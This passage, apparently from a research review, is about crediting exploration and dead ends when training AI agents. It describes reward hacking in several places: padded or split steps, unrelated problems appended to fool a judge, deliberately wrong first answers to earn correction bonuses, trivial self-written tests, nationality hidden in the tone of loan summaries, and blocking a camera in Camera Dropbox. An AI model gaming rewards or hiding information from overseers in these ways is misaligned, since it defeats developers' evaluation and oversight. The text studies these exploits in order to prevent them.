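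If credit is the shift in the agent's own beliefs, the agent gets credit for its mistake at step 5 and then six times as much for retracting it. Its total is 5.77 bits, compared with 1.74 for an agent that reads the date correctly the first time. The more confident an agent is in a false belief, the more credit it gets for giving it up, so it can also gain credit by overstating its confidence in any hypothesis it is about to refute.

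Crediting each step by the fall in uncertainty gives the right total, but it gives the mistake the largest reward and penalizes the correction. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* acknowledges that this measure can reward a model for becoming confidently wrong. The paper instead rewards only increases in the probability of the correct answer, which requires knowing that answer.

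Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the known answer in the same way. They trained small models to play Twenty Questions, in which the model tries to identify a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions. After each question, the model earns credit if the probability it assigns to the secret word has risen. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way found the word in 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a model rewarded only for winning. It also repeated fewer questions, which suggests that credit for changing beliefs can help a model choose better tests.

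Auzina and colleagues count a fall in that probability as zero. They report that this gave the most stable training, but it leaves the loophole open. In the sign-up case, suppose the true cause is the phone form. The agent's probability for it drops from 0.33 to 0.03 at step 5, without penalty, and rises to 0.67 at step 7, which earns 4.32 bits. An agent that read the date correctly would have earned 1 bit. If the developer penalized the drop, both agents would earn 1 bit. The actual reward also includes a penalty for each extra turn, which makes a deliberate detour less attractive.

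Their reward also shows why it is comparatively easy to credit an agent for ruling out a cause without an answer key. Ruling out the tracking fault raises the agent's belief in the true cause by 0.74 bits, whichever of the other three causes that is, so the grader needs to know only how likely the tracking fault was before the test and that the test was sound.

### Replacing the simulator

A judge model could estimate that earlier probability from the evidence the agent had seen. A rough estimate is good enough for a moderately likely cause. If the judge had put the tracking fault at 0.3 or 0.5 instead of 0.4, the credit would have been 0.51 or 1.00 bits instead of 0.74. But the credit rises steeply as the estimate approaches 1. Refuting a cause the judge puts at 0.9 earns 3.32 bits, and refuting one at 0.99 earns 6.64. Capping the credit for any one step would limit the damage from an overconfident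 judge, but it would also give too little credit for a few results that really were surprising.

Another reply is to delay scoring a belief until later evidence can check it. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026), the agent marks each statement in a list about its task as true or false. The reward leaves out any answer that no observation can yet check. Once one can, the credit or blame goes to the step where the agent gave the answer. The claim at step 5 that the price rise came before the fall would therefore lose credit when the agent reread the record at step 7, provided that the claim was compared with the record itself.

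True-or-false statements work for what an agent claims to have observed, but not for how likely it thinks each cause is. An agent that had to declare at step 1 whether the tracking fault was real could say yes and lose credit at step 3, or say no and have no reason to check it. It could not report a 0.4 chance that the fault was real.

A third reply is to audit the agent's beliefs as it works. Research agents often keep a hypothesis after recognising evidence against it. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this fault in roughly a quarter of the failures it classified on two benchmarks. A reward based on the agent's own beliefs would miss a sound refutation that the agent ignored.

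The EpiCompass system keeps a tree of hypotheses and rechecks each one against all the experiments so far, marking every result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The agent then uses these marks to divide its confidence among the hypotheses. On a benchmark where agents must discover altered laws of physics, failures to revise a belief fell from 15.7% of attempts to 9.5%. Removing only the belief updates lowered accuracy on a chemistry benchmark from 79.0% to 67.9%.

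These hypotheses are formulas, so the system can run them and compare their predictions with the data. Nobody can run a hypothesis like "people are put off by the higher price", so a model would have to judge which results conflict with it. EpiCompass also uses beliefs to guide an agent, but it doesn't reward changes in them. Yu and colleagues caution that "Belief change alone is not necessarily progress", and step 5 is a clear example.

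### Surprise and importance

Even with the right probabilities, bits measure how much an investigator learns, not whether it matters. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that throws a fair die. Each throw resolves about 2.58 bits of uncertainty about how the die will land, so an agent rewarded for information could keep throwing it forever.

The agent can avoid this trap if the developer measures only its beliefs about the question. Throwing a die would then earn nothing, because the result has no bearing on why sign-ups fell. Viteri and colleagues show the difference with a machine whose alarm may ring once or never. The agent can either keep a display of random digits and colours running or find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the display goes dark. Rewarding hard-to-predict observations favours keeping the display running,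 while rewarding changes in belief about the alarm favours finding out, as long as later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

AutoDiscovery has no such question to limit it, which may be why its surprises weren't rated more useful than other findings. Even a well-defined question can include distinctions that nobody needs. An agent could spend a long time working out whether a seasonal dip came from school holidays or good weather, and earn up to 1 bit for it, even though the shop would do nothing in either case.

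Frankel and Kamenica's definition ties each valid measure of information to some decision, which suggests a more precise reply. The shop could score a test by how much the result would improve its next decision. Distinguishing holidays from weather would then earn nothing, but ruling out the tracking fault would earn credit because it would keep the shop from paying someone to repair working software. However, the shop would have to estimate the cost of each mistake, and a refutation that left its plans unchanged would earn nothing, even if it turned out to matter later.

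Whether such later uses justify giving credit for information depends partly on how settled the goal is. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies agents that choose actions partly for the information they bring. It proves that when the reward stays fixed, seeking information makes these agents perform worse, and that correcting the size of the information bonus removes the disadvantage but gives no advantage. When the reward changes over time, the corrected bonus does help. If the shop only wants to explain this one fall, it has little reason to give credit for facts beyond that. If it expects to investigate other falls, the finding that its tracking software agrees with the server logs deserves more credit than its 0.74 bits alone would earn, because later investigations can start from it.

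## Scores for exploration from a model judge, and how they are gamed

Measuring credit in bits requires a list of possible causes and a probability for each. An investigator who has to think of something new has no such list, so a developer may instead ask a judge model how much new ground each step covered. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) tried this with agents that write research proposals, in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*. "Night science" means the loose, intuitive side of research, as opposed to the orderly testing of hypotheses.

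### A mark for new ground

The agent starts from the title of a research grant and can take up to five actions. It can search for papers, simulate a debate between experts, or use "spark", which inverts a common assumption in the field. It also writes the proposal. For searches, debates and sparks, it chooses a creativity level from 1 to 5. A search at level 1 uses terms from the grant's title, while one at level 5 looks in distant fields.

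A judge model, GPT-4.1, gives every action before the final write-up two marks from 1 to 5. The exploration mark depends on whether the action covered ground that earlier actions had not, and the first action counts as fully exploratory by default. The contribution mark depends on how much the action added to the novelty, feasibility and quality of the finished proposal. Rescaling each mark s to (s − 3)/2 gives a number between −1 and 1, and an action's score is the average of its two numbers. If the limit is M actions and the agent takes N of them, with scores r₁ to r_N, the process reward is

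(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N − (M − N)) / M.

The subtraction counts every unused action as −1.

A dead end can score fairly well under this scheme. The exploration mark doesn't depend on whether an idea worked, so a new idea that the agent later drops can get 5. If nothing from the idea appears in the proposal, its contribution mark is 1, and the two marks average out to 0, the same as an action that is middling on both. But an irrelevant action can also get 0, because the judge is told to base the exploration mark on whether an action is new and different, not on whether it bears on the problem.

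### What the process reward changed

Kargupta and colleagues train their main models without the process reward, using only GPT-4.1's scores for the finished proposal, which cover its difference from earlier work, its feasibility and its relevance to the problem. They include the process reward in a comparison, where it makes up half of the total reward.

The researchers trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on the titles of 4,414 grants from the US National Science Foundation and kept 491 for testing. The original grant proposals aren't public, so they had a model reconstruct a plausible version of each from the grant's abstract, outcomes and related papers. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the agent's proposal or the reconstruction was more original, and a model trained to predict citations judged which would have more impact. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model won 2.5%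 of the comparisons on originality and 0.5% on citations. GPT-4.1 won 12.2% and 3.9%.

The table shows how often three trained versions of the smaller model won. The first had the full set of actions and creativity levels, the second had the same actions without levels, and in the third the level only changed how random the model's word choices were.

| Agent | Originality, final reward only | Originality, with process reward | Citations, final reward only | Citations, with process reward |
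|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full creativity levels | 56.3% | 61.6% | 29.9% | 26.2% |
| No levels | 46.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 2.1% |
| Levels change randomness only | 19.8% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% |

For the full agent, the process reward raised originality by 5.3 points and lowered predicted citations by 3.7. Both changes could be noise, since the 95% intervals overlap. GPT-5.1 also agreed with human annotators on only 72.4% of the originality comparisons they checked. The process reward severely hurt the agent without levels.

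The process reward's clearest effect on the full agent was to make its proposals less varied. Kargupta and colleagues sorted the proposals into seven kinds of research idea and measured how evenly they were spread, with 1 meaning perfectly even. The reward lowered this score from 0.943 to 0.853, and the intervals don't overlap. So rewarding the agent for covering new ground within each attempt made its proposals as a whole more alike. This may be because the agent used sparks more often, at moderate to high creativity levels. Any agent that finds one kind of action that the judge reliably scores as new has a reason to use it on every problem.

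Kargupta and colleagues never removed the exploration score alone, so it isn't clear whether that score, the contribution score or the penalty for unused actions caused these changes.

### A charge for stopping

Counting unused actions as −1 gives an agent a reason to continue even when it has nothing useful left to do. Suppose it can take five scored actions and stops after three that score 0.5 each. Its process reward is (1.5 − 2)/5 = −0.1. If it adds two empty actions that score 0, the reward rises to 1.5/5 = 0.3. (The same figures hold for six good actions out of ten, followed by four empty ones.)

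Each additional action with a score of r raises the reward by (r + 1)/M, which is zero for an action with the lowest possible marks and positive for any other. An action that gets 2 out of 5 on both marks, which the judge's instructions describe as mostly overlapping with earlier actions, still adds 0.1 when the limit M is five. Under a plain average of the actions taken, the agent that stopped would score 0.5, and the padding would lower its score to 0.3.

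The penalty for stopping early makes sense when agents tend to stop too soon and extra work uses few resources. In this study GPT-4.1 typically searched once, wrote its proposal and stopped. Another search uses few resources and does little harm if it finds nothing useful, and the limit of five keeps the waste small. The penalty is harder to justify when tests cost money or disturb customers, or when the question is already settled. If the shop's agent had tested the phone form first and found it broken, this rule would penalise it for reporting the fault straight away.

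In the sign-up case, the charge corrects one fault in the earlier schemes and introduces another. Suppose the agent can take seven scored actions before its report, and the judge gives these marks:

| Step | Exploration | Contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plans to test the tracking fault | 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 2. Guesses a column name, gets an error | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3. Rules the tracking fault out | 4 | 5 | 0.75 |
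| 4. Drops it and turns to price | 4 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 5. Misreads the date and blames the price rise | 4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 6. Estimates the sign-ups lost to the price rise | 4 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 7. Finds the misreading and drops price | 2 | 5 | 0.25 |

The mistake and the worthless estimate get high exploration marks because nobody had looked at price before. The correction gets a low mark because the agent has to revisit what it has already examined. An agent that read the date correctly would take five scored steps, the last worth 0.75. The next table compares three versions of the investigation.

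| Investigation | Scored steps | Plain average | With −1 for each unused action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after step 4 and names the price rise | 4 | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| Reads the date correctly and names the phone form | 5 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| Misreads the date, corrects it and names the phone form | 7 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Like several earlier schemes, the plain average ranks the agent that stopped early above the one that continued and ruled out the price rise. The penalty for unused actions ranks the early stopper last, but it also gives the top rank to the agent that misread the date, because its mistake took up two actions that would otherwise have counted as −1 each.

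### Splitting steps to collect marks

Scores for steps also depend on what counts as a step, and the agent usually decides that. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained judges for mathematics without using known answers. A model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. They then used these judges to reward a solver in reinforcement learning. One version of the reward was

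0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution).

The solver learned to write more steps. One problem asks for all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The solver used 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, reaching the same correct answer both times. The longer solution uses nine steps to convert the two numbers to base 10, while the shorter one used two.

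Because the reward depends on the share of steps that are correct, extra sound steps dilute an error, as they do with averaged half marks. One wrong step in 19 leaves 94.7% correct, and one in 39 leaves 97.4%. That adds only about 0.01 to the reward, though GRPO's scaling can magnify the gap when the attempts are otherwise equal. In another version of the reward, the number of steps kept growing as the judge had trouble with the longer solutions and marked few steps wrong. The version with the 40% share did worst of the four ways of using the judge's marks.

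A third version divided each step's credit by the number of steps. The solver then put its whole solution into a single step, which earned a perfect step score if the judge passed it.

The most damaging exploit appeared when the solver was rewarded only for the judge's verdict on the whole response. The solver learned to attempt the question and then append an unrelated problem it could solve. In one example, it had to find how many minutes a walk took but gave the walker's speed instead. It then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the judge awarded full marks. Training rewards for two of the three judges reached the maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

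Rewarding the solver for matching the most common of 16 answers also failed. The solver did well for about 150 training steps, then learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The same could happen in open-ended work, where agreement between attempts is a tempting substitute for an answer key.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues stopped the appended problems with strict format rules that allowed one marked answer and nothing after it. With those rules and a reward based only on the judge's final verdict, the solver averaged 47.4% on six sets of competition problems, compared with 43.9% when they trained it on known answers. They also mention penalties on steps but don't define them. On three of the six sets, the solver scored 44.0% with a reward that used the step marks selectively, about 3 points more than with the verdict alone, so step credit may help once the padding is under control.

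The shop's agent could easily split its work in the same way. Step 3 compares a week of sign-ups with the server logs in one query, but the agent could run seven queries, one for each day, and a judge would find nothing wrong with any of them. OpenAI's labellers saw solutions get stuck in long runs of neutral steps even though nobody was rewarding the model for them.

Models also pad by repeating themselves. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to critique answers, which was rewarded more when its critiques matched human ones. When the reward counted only how many of the human points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked until the model began writing the same critique over and over.

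### Paying for corrections

Like Gan and colleagues' repair formula, a bonus for correcting mistakes can give a model a reason to make them. Suppose the model answers a question twice and earns 1 for each correct answer, plus a bonus of α for improving and a penalty of α for getting worse. Write r₁ and r₂ for the two results, each 1 or 0. The total is

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

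A correct first answer raises the total if α is less than 1, makes no difference if α is 1, and lowers the total if α is greater than 1. With α = 10, two correct answers earn 2 points, but a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11.

This is how Abbasloo and Cheng describe the bonus in SCoRe, the method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). SCoRe was designed mainly to address the opposite problem, that a model trained on two attempts tended to repeat its first answer with superficial changes. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps first answers close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both answers, adds the bonus, and reduces the penalty to a tenth of its strength.

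The penalty limits how much a model can worsen its first answers, and the results show no sign that the model did so. Its first answers improved with training. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5%, and changed only 1.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones, down from 15.8%. When Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B with SCoRe, the average accuracy of its first answers rose from 53.3% to 55.3%.

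A more recent paper, *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), does report the exploit. It trained models to answer a question, check the answer and revise it only if the check found it wrong. Normally the answer, the check and the revision each earn their own reward. One experiment removed the reward for the first answer and let the reward for the check count towards it instead. The model then started giving arbitrary first answers, correctly calling them wrong and revising them. Because the experiment removed the direct reason to answer well, it doesn't show how often this happens under reasonable rewards.

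When Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the last output, the model instead approved every answer it gave. Their usual design prevents both problems by rewarding every turn and not passing later rewards back to earlier turns, so a wrong first answer earns no reward from a later correction. They used a bonus of α = 1 and found that raising it to 5 or 10 brought no improvement.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report seeing a model degrade its first answer "in this codebase", but don't say how often. They never reward a correction more than being right twice, and they check that first answers don't get worse during training. A model that refuses to change its answer could still pass that check, so they also penalise refusing a correct challenge. Even so, the trained Qwen model ended on the correct answer in only 53.3% of the cases where it was wrong and its challenger was right, down from 84.1% before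 training.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026), on turning pictures of charts into code, begins by generating a group of second attempts from the same first attempt and training only on the second attempts. Because training doesn't adjust the first attempt, the model can't raise its reward by making that attempt worse. The drawback is that nothing directly rewards a good first attempt, although first attempts improved anyway.

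These safeguards are harder to apply to an open-ended investigation, which has no marked first attempt and no known answer to check against. The agent can state a false belief at any point and withdraw it later, as the shop's agent does with the price rise. A developer could at least count how many of the agent's statements contradict the data it has read, and see whether that number rises once corrections earn a bonus. Penalising every mistake or dead end in the written reasoning is also risky, because it can teach a model to stop writing them down.

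### Defences that keep some credit

Developers can make exploration credit harder to exploit without abandoning it, but each defence also reduces the credit for some honest work.

**A cap** limits the reward for repetition. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes an agent that learned to put a mobile robot in risky situations to find its faults. Rewarded for the total risk over time, it kept creating medium-risk situations instead of provoking collisions. Ending such episodes early reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Rewarding only the riskiest moment eliminated it in the test runs and found more collisions. In an investigation, though, rewarding only the best step would give credit for ruling out the tracking fault or the price rise, but not both. A cap of three eliminations would suit the shop's problem, which has four possible causes, but would be too low for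 a doctor considering twenty.

*Stop Summation* scores a solution by its worst step, so extra good steps can't raise the score. This largely avoided the training collapse that summed scores had caused. But steps after the worst one earn nothing, so if the misread date is the worst step of the sign-up investigation, the correction at step 7 gets no credit.

**A penalty for each step** removes the incentive to pad if it exceeds the credit an empty step earns. It also discourages useful tests with modest expected gains. With credit equal to expected gain in bits and a penalty of 0.5 bits, the agent would still check the tracking fault first, for an expected 0.97 bits. It would have no reason to start with a decisive check of the seasonal dip, which has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, even if that check took only seconds. Scaling the penalty to the time and resources each test takes would help.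 A penalty that is too high can also push a model into very short answers. *Stop Summation* lists solutions with one step, or none, among the ways its models exploited process rewards.

**Rewarding only successful attempts** keeps an agent from earning points for busy work that leads nowhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes an agent that earned separate points for good working habits and for correct answers. By training step 1302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The guide argues that changing the weights on the two kinds of points only moves the problem elsewhere, and instead awards points for habits only when the answer is correct. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports the same pattern with ordinary step scores, which rose as the outputs became repetitive and accuracy declined. Its method avoided this by tying each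 step's score to the final result.

Giving exploration credit only when an investigation succeeds works badly for dead ends, because a sound test in a failed investigation earns nothing. In open-ended work, the agent could also exploit the judge that evaluates the final report. Potential-based shaping prevents the agent from earning credit by going in circles without requiring the investigation to succeed, but it can't give a dead end any lasting value.

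The simplest rule is to give **no credit for repeats**, and it is built into the exploration mark. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the researchers responded to the repeated critiques by telling the judge to check for repetition before scoring. Such a check catches copies more easily than restatements like those in the 39-step solution. The rule also discourages rechecking, which is how the shop's agent found the misread date at step 7. A fairer rule would give credit for a repeated test when there is a specific reason to doubt the first result, such as conflicting findings, but the judge would have to assess whether the agent's reason was good.

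## Approval of a step before its result is known

Kargupta and colleagues' judge scores each action after the agent has finished, and half of the score depends on how much the action added to the final proposal. A judge can instead score a test before anyone knows its result, based on whether it is a good choice given the evidence so far, so that a sensible test earns the same credit whether it succeeds or fails. Some scientific journals have worked this way for over a decade, and Google DeepMind has tried a version of it to train AI models.

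### Journals that accept a study before its data exist

Journals ordinarily decide whether to publish a study after reviewers have read the results. With a Registered Report, the journal decides before the results are known. As Henderson and Chambers (2022) explain in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*, researchers submit an introduction, hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan, which they revise in response to reviewers' criticism. The editor decides on the basis of the research question and the rigour of the methods. A successful plan receives "in-principle acceptance", which commits the journal to publishing the final paper.

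The commitment depends on the researchers following the agreed methods, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists. They can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, but may add analyses they hadn't planned. The journal therefore judges the choice of test in advance and its execution afterwards, but not whether the hypothesis was supported.

The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. A small precursor ran in parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, from 1976 to 1992. *Registered Reports*, an early paper advocating the format, argues that negative results matter for theory. If a theory predicts that an earlier result will recur and a large enough study fails to find it, a difference between the two studies that researchers had thought irrelevant may mark the limits of the effect.

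### What changed when results stopped counting

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with 152 ordinary papers. To find the ordinary papers, they searched 633 journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis" and drew a random sample. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

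They suggest that the format reduces publication bias (the preference of journals and authors for positive results), false positives from flexible analysis, or both. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure those two problems alone, because the studies weren't randomly assigned to a format and researchers may choose this one for hypotheses they doubt.

Most later comparisons found a difference in the same direction. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, examined a parapsychology registry whose administrators review each plan before accepting it and ask for changes to almost every one. The data supported 16 of 100 hypotheses in registered studies and 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered studies from the same journals. The two groups covered similar topics, so subject matter is a less likely explanation for the difference, but they could still differ in quality or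 sample size.

Reviewing the plan seems to matter more than merely writing it down. Wiseman and Watt summarise two comparisons in psychology in which Registered Reports, alone or mixed with other preregistered studies, had a lower share of positive results than other studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). In a third comparison, the preregistered studies only had a plan posted on a registry, usually with little scrutiny, and about 68% of results were positive in both groups. Wiseman and Watt suggest that a registry works only with serious scrutiny and public records, though a single comparison that found no difference is weak evidence for that. Registering a plan also doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. In about a third of preregistered clinical trials, the main outcome in the published paper differs from the one in the plan.

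A low success rate might simply mean that the format attracts weak studies. To test this, 353 researchers compared 29 Registered Reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* summarises the findings. The raters judged the Registered Reports much more rigorous in method and analysis and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria. The Center for Open Science (2021) notes in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* that the study was observational, so more careful researchers may have chosen the format.

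The most useful finding for dead ends is that 44% of researchers' first hypotheses are supported when they know that a journal will publish whatever they find. They get the same credit for the hypotheses that fail as for the others.

### Training on an overseer's forecast

Google DeepMind's version gives credit for each step instead of a whole study. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduce it in *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". They wanted to stop models from learning long-range cheating that no overseer would recognise. They call this multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by an undesired strategy and at least two of its steps are necessary for the score but not sufficient alone.

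Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows it. If step i earns the reward rᵢ, its total credit is

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

where γ is again the discount on later rewards. Under MONA, the credit for step i is

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The training is myopic, or short-sighted, because no later reward flows back. The approval is far-sighted, because the overseer thinks ahead. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

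Aᵢ resembles the change in the chance of success that Xi and colleagues used as credit, but Farquhar and colleagues require that it be estimated without observing what the agent's action led to. This rules out estimates from sampled continuations, such as those in *Math-Shepherd*. The overseer may be a person, a model trained on human ratings, or a research team, as long as it predicts the action's consequences.

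They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive at step i to influence any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad step look good.

### Three environments that invite cheating

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA in three environments. In the first two, both agents were versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and received the same rewards at each step. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited each step with later rewards.

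The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned a reward for passing them. A judge model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

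In the loan task, the agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the right answer matched nationality every time and the applicant's finances 70% of the time. Each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached roughly that score, while the ordinary agent scored higher by encoding nationality in the tone of its rewritten applications. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not change.

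In the Camera Dropbox game, an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera ends the game when it detects this, but the agent can block the camera with another box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from Farquhar and colleagues' published data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

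The last result comes from nearly perfect approval, which the researchers computed from a program that already solved the task in the intended way. Adding random noise to the approval made the fully short-sighted agent less reliable. Letting the agent also learn from rewards a few steps ahead restored good performance without cheating, at least for some numbers of steps, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back.

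Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one trained from examples. It used two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and one predicting cheating, and the approval was the difference between their predictions. The best run showed no cheating, but the agent completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned overseer is good enough.

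### What follows for a test that fails

Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss failed hypotheses, so the consequences for dead ends are inferred from their design. When the shop's agent queries the server logs, the overseer has to approve or disapprove before the logs come back, so the approval can't depend on what they show. Credit worked back from the verdict, by contrast, penalised step 3 for its negative result. Once the logs are back, the agent earns approval for choosing the best next step given what they show.

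The same design should prevent some of the exploits that step rewards encourage. An agent gains nothing by misreading a date at step 5 so that it can earn approval for correcting it at step 7, because the later approval doesn't count toward the earlier step. Jiang and colleagues used the same method to stop models from giving wrong first answers on purpose. An agent also gains nothing by splitting one query into seven to collect seven approvals, since each choice is compared only with the alternatives at that moment. But the agent would still make needless queries if the overseer approved of them.

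This protection holds only if the approval remains a forecast. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's rating of each loan summary with the score that a fixed copy of the model earned by making the decision from that summary. The cheating returned, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the profitable decision. By analogy, an overseer who approves the log check only after seeing whether it helped is again rewarding results.

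### The price of approving only what makes sense

An agent trained on approval can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. MONA would have made that move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Similarly, an investigator graded by foresight gets credit for a sensible test that fails, but too little for a strange test that turns out to settle the question.

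The loss need not be total. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how an expert values each possible action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, measured by the task's own reward, because it always picks the highest-valued action and the expert may not. An overseer can also recognise a good plan without being able to devise it, so they expect that the best approval will often come from an overseer who judges whether the agent could make good use of a step. Approving only steps that would help the overseer finish the task themselves would be safer but more restrictive.

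The MONA paper recommends its method for cases where people can't evaluate outcomes well and don't trust their own ability to judge the steps along the way. It doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, where it suggests developers can still detect and patch most cheating. Open-ended inquiry fits the first condition, since its outcomes are hard to evaluate. The second condition is awkward for MONA because approval also relies on judging steps. The paper argues that an overseer who can't spot a bad plan across twenty steps may still be able to tell whether a single step is sensible.

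### Grading one decision at a time

To judge a step by foresight, a grader needs to know the situation in which the agent took it. In *Decision-Centric Research*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark around such situations. They describe each one as a "research state" containing the question, hypotheses, method, experiments, evidence, claims, resources and history. They ask a separate question about each choice, such as whether the evidence is sufficient, what to do next and whether to stop. The possible answers to one question are continue, modify, branch and abandon, which cover most of what can happen to a line of inquiry.

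They defined 24 such types of decision and built 2,000 cases covering ten of them. They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to pick the right answer from the research state. In a field of research absent from training, it was right on 89.4% of cases, while a copy trained on the same questions without the research state was right on 27.8%. On whether to continue or abandon, the two models scored 96.7% and 26.7%, and guessing would get 25%.

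We would hope to see that gap if context determines whether it is right to abandon an idea. In the shop example, it matters whether the agent drops the idea of a tracking fault after step 3 or immediately after step 2.

But the labels come from rules that the researchers wrote, so the score measures agreement with those rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model given the full research state, agreed with only 36.4% of the labels overall and 26.0% on the direction question. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a model that couldn't see the labels matched them in 15 of 60 cases, about what guessing would achieve. Either capable models judge research decisions very badly, or the rules reflect a convention that a competent researcher wouldn't arrive at independently. If the second is true, the benchmark is a poor basis for overseeing research, even if a small model can learn to match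 its labels.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues also have their model return a short list of possible answers instead of one. The lists averaged 1.5 options and contained the rule's answer 97.1% of the time. With better labels, a grader could use such lists to mark down only the choices outside them, which would allow for reasonable disagreement about when to give up.

### A register of hypotheses

A grader who arrives after the investigation needs proof of what the agent believed before each test. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, propose keeping that proof in a register called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. When the agent proposes a hypothesis, it records the probability it assigns, its reasons and an observation the hypothesis predicts. It can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and explaining the change. It can mark a hypothesis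 "supported" only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only if it is 0.2 or below. It can mark a hypothesis it can no longer test "dormant", with a reason. The agent can add entries to the register but can't alter or delete them.

The researchers tested this on three questions about which crystal structures are favoured in a simulation, and why. Without the register, an agent based on GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its research steps on tests and recorded no changes of belief. With it, the agent proposed 10 to 20 hypotheses per question and gave each a final status. In one investigation, it proposed an explanation based on the atoms' electronic structure with a confidence of 0.50, which the evidence lowered to 0.14. A refined version started at 0.58 and ended at 0.18. Takahara and Mizoguchi report that these two refutations redirected the search towards an exception that survived in the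 final rule. A grader could trace that contribution in the register, but a score based only on the final rule would not reflect it.

Such a record would let a grader check several things that a final report usually hides:

- **The prediction.** Did the agent state what it expected to see before it looked? If the prediction appears only after the result, the test earns no credit for foresight.
- **The prior probability.** Was the hypothesis likely enough to be worth testing? The expected information gain from the earlier section needs this number, and a register supplies the agent's own version of it.
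- **The reason for leaving.** Did evidence lower the probability, or did the agent lose interest? Dropping the tracking fault after the failed query at step 2 would leave an open entry at 0.4.
- **The verdict.** Does the attached evidence support it? At step 8 the phone form stands at 0.67, so the register would refuse the label "supported", and the agent would have to test the form or shelve the question.

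The register records what the agent writes, which may be false. The agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. At step 5, the shop's agent could have attached its misreading as evidence, raised the probability of the price-rise hypothesis to 0.95 and declared it supported. The permanent log would at least show the misreading beside the later correction. An agent could also run a test privately and register the hypothesis afterwards, so a grader would have to compare the register with the full record of what the agent ran. The grader would need the same comparison to find failures the agent didn't report.

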